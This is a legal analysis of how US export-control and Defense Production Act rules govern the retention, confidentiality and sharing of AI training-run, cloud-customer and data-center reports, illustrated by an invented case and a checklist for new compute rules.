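Officials can sometimes stop a company from deleting records while they seek legal authority to see them. Under the Stored Communications Act, a government agency can require a cloud provider to preserve existing records for 90 days and can extend this for another 90. Under Part 762 of the export regulations, once BIS asks for a record, formally or informally, the company may not destroy it without permission, even after the five-year retention period ends.

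BIS's survey regulations give it no similar power over a developer's training logs. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, even if the investigation has not begun, but a developer that deletes its logs to save storage costs does not commit this crime.

BIS may not survey companies for data it can get elsewhere. But when it issued its survey regulations, it explained in the Federal Register (2015) that it could still ask for data that another agency held but BIS could not obtain. A company could therefore have to give the same information to two agencies because one would not share it with the other. BIS may also exempt a company that has been in business for less than a year, which could matter for a new AI developer with a lot of money and chips.

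### Who may release the reports

The protection for information sent to BIS depends on the law under which BIS collected it.

| | Training-run reports and surveys | Validated end-user reports | Cloud providers' training reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of protection | DPA section 705(d) and 15 CFR 702.3 | Export Control Reform Act section 1761(h) | Confidentiality rule in 15 CFR Part 7 |
| Who may approve publication | Under Secretary for Industry and Security | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary |
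| Ground for publication | Secrecy would be contrary to the interest of the national defence | Release is in the national interest | The law requires or authorises it |
| Penalty for leaking in the provision itself | Up to $10,000 or one year in prison, or both | None | None |
| Other federal agencies | Not mentioned | Duty to share with enforcement agencies; others case by case | On request, for national security |
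| Congress | Not mentioned | On request by a committee's chair or ranking minority member | On request by a committee |
| Freedom of information requests | Very probably exempt under section 705(d) | Expressly exempt | Only the general exemptions apply |

The Trade Secrets Act partly fills the gaps in the row on leaks. The Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, and a convicted employee also loses their job. The Act would have applied to all three kinds of report.

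Section 705(d) of the DPA protects information if the government deems it confidential or if the company asks for confidential treatment. BIS's regulations deem all survey answers confidential, and in the Federal Register BIS promised the same treatment for its proposed quarterly reports. But the regulations cover only information submitted "in response to a survey", and BIS did not propose to change that wording. A company would have sent its quarterly notice without receiving a survey. A cautious company would have asked for confidential treatment in every notice, since the request alone is enough for the statute to apply.

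"Confidential" in these regulations does not mean classified, a distinction BIS made in 2015. The label alone therefore does not trigger the security clearance and storage rules for classified documents. This makes commenters' worries about how BIS would store the reports somewhat more credible.

Section 705(d) also limits disclosure of the information but does not limit how the government uses it. BIS assures survey recipients that their answers will not affect their eligibility for government funding. It makes no similar promise about new regulations, so officials could have used a developer's answers to help decide which AI models to put under export controls.

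The U.S. Code's protection for export information covers applications for an authorisation and anything submitted under a reporting requirement. Such submissions would have included data centers' half-yearly reports, the AI Diffusion Framework's worldwide chip accountings and the emails about small orders. The protection also covers information obtained in connection with international agreements or obligations, and so perhaps the assurances that host governments were to give about data centers.

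The Commerce Secretary can publish export information more easily than the Under Secretary can publish survey answers, because "national interest" is a wider ground than national defence. For example, if a data center in Abu Dhabi reported renting chips to a company that supplied the Chinese army, the Secretary might decide that naming the customer served the national interest, even if the data center objected.

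The data center would have had trouble challenging that decision in court. Since *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), companies have been able to use the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) to try to stop an agency from releasing their confidential information. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the department's export-control decisions from judicial review under the APA.

Cloud providers' training reports would have had the weakest protection from disclosure. BIS proposed to put the cloud rules in Part 7, which already had a confidentiality provision written for reviews of foreign technology in US supply chains. That provision barred public release except where the law required it, as the Freedom of Information Act can. The Act lets an agency refuse a request if another statute requires secrecy, but a regulation requiring secrecy is not enough for this exemption. Commerce would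 have had to rely mainly on the general exemption for confidential business information, and a journalist could have challenged its use of that exemption in court.

Commerce would probably have won a legal dispute over customers' names and payment details, which providers keep private. Part 7 also let the department share non-public material with allied governments for national security purposes, so it could have given the Japanese government a report on a Japanese company's training run. BIS moved the Part 7 supply-chain rules to Part 791 in July 2024, and a final cloud rule would presumably have gone there too.

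### Sharing inside government

A law that bars publication may still allow one agency to give the information to another. Export law requires officials who learn something relevant to enforcing export controls to pass it to the other agencies that enforce them, unless doing so would endanger intelligence or police sources. A customer list mailed to BIS from Malaysia could therefore reach the Department of Homeland Security without becoming public.

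The previous export statute was less explicit, and officials asked whether Commerce could give companies' information to police and intelligence agencies without first finding that sharing it was in the national interest. The Justice Department's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* concluded that it could, because the statute's confidentiality clause prevented release to the public but not to other federal agencies.

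The DPA is harder to interpret. Section 705(d) prohibits officials from publishing or disclosing confidential information but does not specify to whom. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the section had a second paragraph until 1992 for information collected by the Office of Price Stabilization, a Korean War agency. It barred disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department.

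The old paragraph can support either reading of whether the surviving one lets agencies share information with each other. The old paragraph explicitly barred such sharing and the surviving one does not, which suggests that sharing is allowed. But the old paragraph also treated giving information to another agency as a kind of disclosure, so the surviving paragraph's general ban on disclosure may cover sharing too. The reading that allows sharing fits BIS's practice better, because BIS conducts surveys at the request of other agencies and chooses the survey recipients with them. However, BIS could give those agencies a finished study without the companies' individual answers.

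BIS would have had a practical reason to share AI developers' answers with other agencies, because it had little experience judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and they had more. If it did, the Paperwork Reduction Act would subject the officials who received the answers to the same penalties for leaking as BIS's own staff.

Congress has a clear right to export information. Either the chair or the ranking minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can request it, so the minority party can get it without the majority's help. The committee may not disclose what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The Government Accountability Office also has access, but may disclose such information only to Congress.

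Section 705(d) gives Congress no such right to the survey answers, so a committee that wanted AI developers' replies might have to bargain for them. Fisher (2001), in *Congressional Access to Executive Branch Information*, described how Congress can press the executive branch by issuing subpoenas, cutting budgets or blocking nominations. Officials who had promised companies confidentiality might well resist, but they could not rely on the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions, which do not apply to Congress.

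### The Defense Production Act's expiry dates

The DPA lapsed after 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November through *Public Law 119-37* (2025). According to the Congressional Research Service, that law extended the act to 30 January 2026, and the annual defence bill then extended it to 30 September 2026.

Congress has very probably extended the DPA again, to 11 December 2026, when it would lapse without another extension. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft spending bill (2026) had a section on extending the DPA, and neighbouring sections used that date. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the president signed the finished law on 2 September, funding the government until 11 December. The text in the Congressional Record's *Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027* (2026) has a division for such extensions.

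BIS might still be able to survey AI developers after the Defense Production Act lapses. Section 705(a) grants the power to collect information while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". If the act expired on 11 December 2026, that power would last until 11 December 2028. A company could object that section 705 is one of the provisions that expire, so the power would end with the act. But the two-year extension would then have no effect, so BIS has the better argument.

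The lapse also made it unclear whether leaking the answers BIS already had was still a crime under section 705(d), which has no two-year extension. Section 706(b) preserves prosecutions for offences committed before the act expires, so an official who leaked an answer in August 2025 could still face trial. It does not clearly cover a leak in October, during the six-week lapse. Congress could not have fixed this afterwards, because the Constitution forbids punishing an act that was legal at the time. The Trade Secrets Act applied throughout, so leaking business secrets would still have been a crime.

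A company could also argue that it gained a right to confidentiality when it answered the survey in 2024, since section 706(b) also preserves existing rights. A partial precedent from export law is *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. Department of Commerce* (2003), in which a federal appeals court let the Commerce Department withhold licensing data even though the export statute had lapsed. But presidents had kept the export controls in force under emergency powers during that lapse, and the president did nothing comparable for the DPA in October 2025.

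Validated end-user reports do not have this problem, because the Export Control Reform Act has no expiry date. Any emails BIS had received about small orders remained protected after it rescinded the AI Diffusion Framework.

### Returning or deleting the government's copies

A company cannot make BIS return or delete its reports just because a program has ended. Neither the DPA nor the Export Control Reform Act gives companies that right, and federal records law would usually prevent BIS from agreeing. Information that an agency receives in the course of its work generally becomes a federal record, which the agency may destroy only under a schedule approved by the Archivist of the United States.

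The disposal schedule therefore matters more to a company than what happens to the rule. In its published accounts of the January 2024 survey, BIS gives no date for disposing of the answers. If BIS shared them with another agency, that agency would follow its own schedule and might still hold copies after BIS had deleted its own.

BIS may also have to transfer records of lasting value to the National Archives. Statutory limits on access generally still apply there until the records are 30 years old, though the Archivist can extend them. If the answers to the 2024 survey went to the Archives, researchers might be able to read them from 2054. By then the developers' training plans would have no commercial value, but a description of how to misuse a model to make a weapon might still be dangerous.

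## One company's records followed through every rule

The following case is invented. A US cloud provider opens a cluster of 150,000 H100 chips on 1 May 2025. The cluster is large enough to report under BIS's proposed quarterly rule. The provider rents 50,000 chips each to a US developer, a French developer and a Singapore reseller. The reseller rents its share to an Indonesian developer. Each of the three developers plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. At 40 percent of the chips' maximum speed, each run takes about 117 days and ends around 26 August. The provider also sells 8,000 H100s to a Malaysian company with an approved data center.

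The case assumes that the cloud proposal and the quarterly proposal both took effect as written on 1 February 2025, without the grace period that BIS expected to give cloud providers. The first quarterly filing date is therefore 15 April. Because the cloud proposal left its threshold to be set later, the case uses the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations. It applies the October 2024 rule to the Malaysian data center, without the AI Diffusion Framework's changes.

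| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | All three developers sign contracts; the provider and the reseller have checked the identities of the foreign ones |
| 18 March | The provider's report on the French run reaches Commerce; the reseller's report on the Indonesian run reaches the provider |
| 2 April | Deadline for the provider to forward the reseller's report to Commerce |
| 15 April | The provider notifies BIS of the cluster, and the US developer notifies BIS of its run |
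| 1 May | The cluster opens and the runs begin |
| 12 May | The provider ships the chips to Malaysia |
| 15 July | The data center's first half-year report is due, as are the next quarterly emails |
| 26 August | The runs end |
| 30 September | The French developer uses its account for the last time and closes it |
| 15 January 2026 | The data center's second half-year report is due |
| 30 September 2027 | The minimum period for keeping the French developer's identity file ends |
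| 12 May 2030 | The minimum period for keeping the export records ends, if nothing further happens to the chips |

### The French run and the US run

The French and US developers sign on the same day for the same number of chips. The provider has to report the French run to Commerce by 18 March. Once the provider establishes that the US developer and its beneficial owners are all US persons, it has no further duties under the cloud rule for that customer. Commerce learns of the US run only from the developer, on 15 April, four weeks after it learned of the French run.

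The gap would have been longer if both companies had first planned their runs and signed on 16 April. The provider would have had to report the French run by 1 May, but the US developer's notice would not have been due until 15 July, 75 days after training began.

Commerce also learns more about the French developer's identity than the US developer's, but less about what the French model can do. It receives information about the French developer's owners, its payment details and connection records, and an estimate of the run's size. The US developer first sends a short email, then answers questions about security, model weights and red-team tests. Nobody has to report red-team results for the French model.

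Both sets of information arrive too early to be complete. The provider reports the French developer's IP addresses six weeks before training starts, so Commerce's copy omits the connections made during the run, which go into the provider's own file. If BIS sends the US developer its questions on 25 April, the answers are due on 25 May, three months before the model is finished. BIS could ask for test results after the developer's October notice, but the draft does not clearly require that notice to mention a run that ended in August.

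The cloud rule gives officials no customer file they could use to check the US developer's answers. One sentence in the Bureau of Industry and Security draft would require a provider to record all the information it obtained while checking identities, which could include proof that a customer was American. But another paragraph excludes such a customer's account from the rules, and the two-year retention period applies only to records about foreign customers and owners.

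The provider's bill would be useful evidence if it survived. In 117 days, 50,000 H100s can perform at most 5 × 10^26 operations. If the US developer claimed that its run had stayed below 10^26, that could be true only if the chips had averaged less than 20 percent of their maximum speed or spent part of the time on other work. The provider will probably keep the bill for its accounts, but the cloud rule does not require it to. The Stored Communications Act could also prevent the provider from handing over usage records without legal process.

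Changing the company that signs the contract changes who reports:

- If the French developer rents the chips through a Delaware subsidiary, the subsidiary has to notify BIS because it is a US company. The provider also has to report, because the subsidiary is acting for a foreign company.
- If the US developer rents them through an Irish subsidiary, the provider has to report the run, but the subsidiary does not.
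- If the Irish subsidiary trains the model on its own chips in Dublin, neither proposal clearly requires anyone to report.

Only the Delaware arrangement gives BIS reports on the same run from two companies, and even there the provider might argue that the account is exempt. The draft exempts an account opened for the use of a US company whose beneficial owners are all US persons. Beneficial owners are individuals, so a subsidiary of a French company with many small shareholders might have no foreign beneficial owners. The exemption would then depend on whether the subsidiary opened the account for its own use or its parent's.

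The provider's foreign business also makes BIS more likely to assess it. When BIS chooses which providers to assess, the draft lets it consider whether a foreign customer is likely to use a provider's services to train a qualifying model. The draft lists no similar risk for US customers.

### The Indonesian developer behind the reseller

Commerce learns about the reseller before it learns about any of the runs, because the provider must send Commerce a certification form about a new foreign reseller's identity checks before serving that reseller. The provider also keeps an identity file on the reseller, which is its foreign customer.

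The identity file on the Indonesian developer is in Singapore. The reseller copies the developer's name, owners, payment details and connection records into its report, which the provider must receive by 18 March and forward to Commerce by 2 April. The reseller, the provider and Commerce then all hold the same details. Commerce may receive them 15 days later than the French developer's, although both signed on 3 March.

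The provider knows that the reseller rents 50,000 chips, so it would recognise an estimate of 10^27 operations in 117 days as impossible if the reseller's report gave one. It cannot tell from its own records whether an estimate of 10^26 is too low. It also cannot independently check who owns the Indonesian developer, because it has never dealt with that company.

The French developer would probably find out that the provider had given Commerce its details, because the draft's definition of a Customer Identification Program includes how a provider will notify customers when it discloses identifying information. The draft sets no date or method for this notice, and a reseller's customer might have to rely on the reseller to pass it on.

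### The chips in Malaysia

Before it ships the 8,000 chips, the provider must obtain a certification from the data center and agree on when to send written notice of the shipment. It must keep these records for five years. Under the October 2024 rule in the Federal Register, the data center and any re-exporter must send half-year reports to BIS, but the provider does not have to.

Suppose the chips arrive on 20 May. The data center includes them in its July report, with the date and the recipient.

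On 1 September, the French developer copies its finished model to Malaysia and rents the 8,000 chips to fine-tune it. Both proposals count fine-tuning as training, but neither applies here because the French developer is not a US person, and the service belongs to a Malaysian company and runs outside the United States. BIS first sees the French developer's name in the data center's report of 15 January 2026, four and a half months after the work began. The report does not have to include an estimate of the number of operations.

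If the French developer leaves in November, the data center might not report it at all, since the rule covers "current" customers. The US provider probably won't know where the model went. It must keep the French developer's identity file, but that duty doesn't require it to record copies of the weights.

### Matching the reports

BIS would have had to combine records from different offices to follow the French developer from the US cluster to Malaysia. Data center reports under the October 2024 rule go to the Office of Exporter Services. The Federal Register notice on quarterly reports lists an official in the Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security as the contact. The cloud draft directs reports of violations to the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, which would presumably have handled the training reports too. None of the three texts requires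 these offices to compare what they receive.

They would have had good reason to. For example, BIS could compare companies' reported runs with the size of the cluster. At 40 percent use, 150,000 H100s perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in 117 days. The French and Indonesian runs account for 4 × 10^26, or the work of about 100,000 chips. If no US developer sent a notice, BIS could ask the provider what the other 50,000 were used for.

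The comparison cannot prove that a developer hid a run, because the remaining chips might have been used that summer to answer users' questions, which no one has to report. BIS would also have to ask how many chips the cluster contains, since that is not one of the draft's required questions.

BIS receives some facts from two companies that are not independent sources. The provider may have to describe the cluster's security because it owns the cluster, and the US developer may have to do so because it is training a model there. The developer would have to get most of its answer from the provider, so if the provider exaggerated its protections, both answers would probably contain the same exaggeration.

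The records of the Malaysian shipment are a better check because the provider and the data center create them for different reasons. The provider wants payment for 8,000 chips, and the data center has to account for what it received.

### What is missing by January 2028

In January 2028, investigators find hackers using one of the three models and want to know who trained it and how. The provider may have deleted its file on the French developer more than three months earlier. If Commerce has kept its report from March 2025, it still has the developer's name and payment details. The record of connections during the run may be gone.

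The Indonesian developer's file may have been kept longer if the developer's account stayed open. The file is in Singapore, and the two-year rule does not clearly apply to the reseller. For this developer too, the report the provider forwarded in April 2025 may be the easiest record for US officials to obtain.

BIS may have the US developer's notices and answers, along with any test results it asked for. The developer may have deleted the training logs and raw results behind them, though the provider may still have the bill.

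The final number of operations may be missing for all three runs. The provider and the reseller reported estimates before training began, and it is unclear whether either had to send a correction if a foreign developer later extended its run. BIS may have the US developer's final total, but only if it asked for it.

The Malaysian data center's logs may have disappeared too, unless its approval letter required it to keep them. The provider must keep its export file until 2030. Investigators could use that file to establish when the chips left the United States, but not what the French developer did with them.

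### The records side by side

The table adds two records from outside the case's assumptions: the January 2024 survey and the worldwide chip accounting that the AI Diffusion Framework would have required. The last column shows what actually happened.

| Record | Creator | Keeper and period | What government receives | Deadline | Inspection right | Legal force actually reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
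| Answers to the January 2024 survey | US developer, if BIS surveyed it | BIS; no set period for the developer | The answers | Set by BIS | Defense Production Act power over existing records | Binding; BIS collected answers |
| Cluster notice and answers | Provider | BIS; no set period for the provider | Short email, then answers | 15 April 2025; answers 30 days after questions | None in the draft; same statutory power | Proposal only |
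| US run: notice and answers | US developer | BIS; no set period for the developer | Short email, then answers on training, weights, security and tests | Same | Same | Proposal only |
| French identity file | Provider | Provider, to at least 30 September 2027 | Nothing routinely, apart from details in the training report | Before the account opens, then updated | Commerce may request the written program and an audit; customer files not mentioned | Proposal only |
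| Evidence that the US developer is American | Provider | Provider; no set period | Nothing routinely | Before the provider treats the account as exempt | No express right to the evidence | Proposal only |
| French training report | Provider | Commerce; no set period for the provider | Identity, payment and connection details; facts about the run | 18 March 2025 | Follow-up questions | Proposal only |
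| Indonesian identity file | Reseller | Reseller, probably for two years after closure or last use | Nothing routinely, apart from details in the training report | Before the account opens, then updated | Commerce may request the reseller's written program through the provider | Proposal only |
| Indonesian training report | Reseller | Provider and Commerce; no set period for the companies | Same information as for the French run | 18 March to the provider; 2 April to Commerce | Follow-up questions | Proposal only |
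| Export certification and shipment records | Provider and data center | Provider, to at least 12 May 2030; no explicit period for the data center | Nothing routinely under the program | Certification before first shipment; notice as agreed | Review on request, including on site | Final rule; no approved data center known |
| Data center's half-year reports | Data center | BIS and data center; no explicit period for the data center's logs | Chips, deliveries, customers and use, as appropriate | 15 July 2025 and 15 January 2026 | Review on request, including on site | Final rule; no report known |
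| Worldwide chip accounting | Company approved under the framework | Company, for five years | Chips by type and facility, and total computing power | 1 February and 1 August | Audit and on-site inspection | Took effect but never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 |
| Logs showing a run's actual operations | Developer | No required keeper or period | Nothing routinely | None | Only whatever logs survive | No duty proposed |

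### A checklist for a new compute rule

The rule of 19 November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips provides examples for most of these checks.

1. Find out whether the document is in force and whether the agency enforces it. The November rule already applies, although BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it. The code of regulations alone can mislead: the Commerce Department told GAO that the AI Diffusion Framework would stay in the code until the department completed the process of rescinding it.

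2. Identify what starts the duty and whether a later event can start it again. Under the November rule, a change in a data center's customers after the sale can require a licence, even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster.

3. Check what the rule adds together. Because the November rule counts linked data centers together, their operator needs a record of how its sites share resources, workloads and data as well as a count of chips at each one.

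4. For each report, look for a duty to keep the evidence behind it. Note who has that duty, how long it lasts and which event starts the clock.

5. Change the nationality of the customer, then of its parent company, and see who has to file. Under the November rule, a sale of advanced chips to a US-headquartered company in Malaysia needs only a report, but a sale to a French company there generally needs a licence.

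6. Look for another record of the same fact, made by a company with a different interest. A buyer's inventory can contradict a seller's invoices. Two reports copied from the same file cannot.

7. Find out which office receives the information, which law protects it and who can explain the rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the November rule. A company unsure about a definition may therefore need an answer from officials outside the agency that receives its reports.
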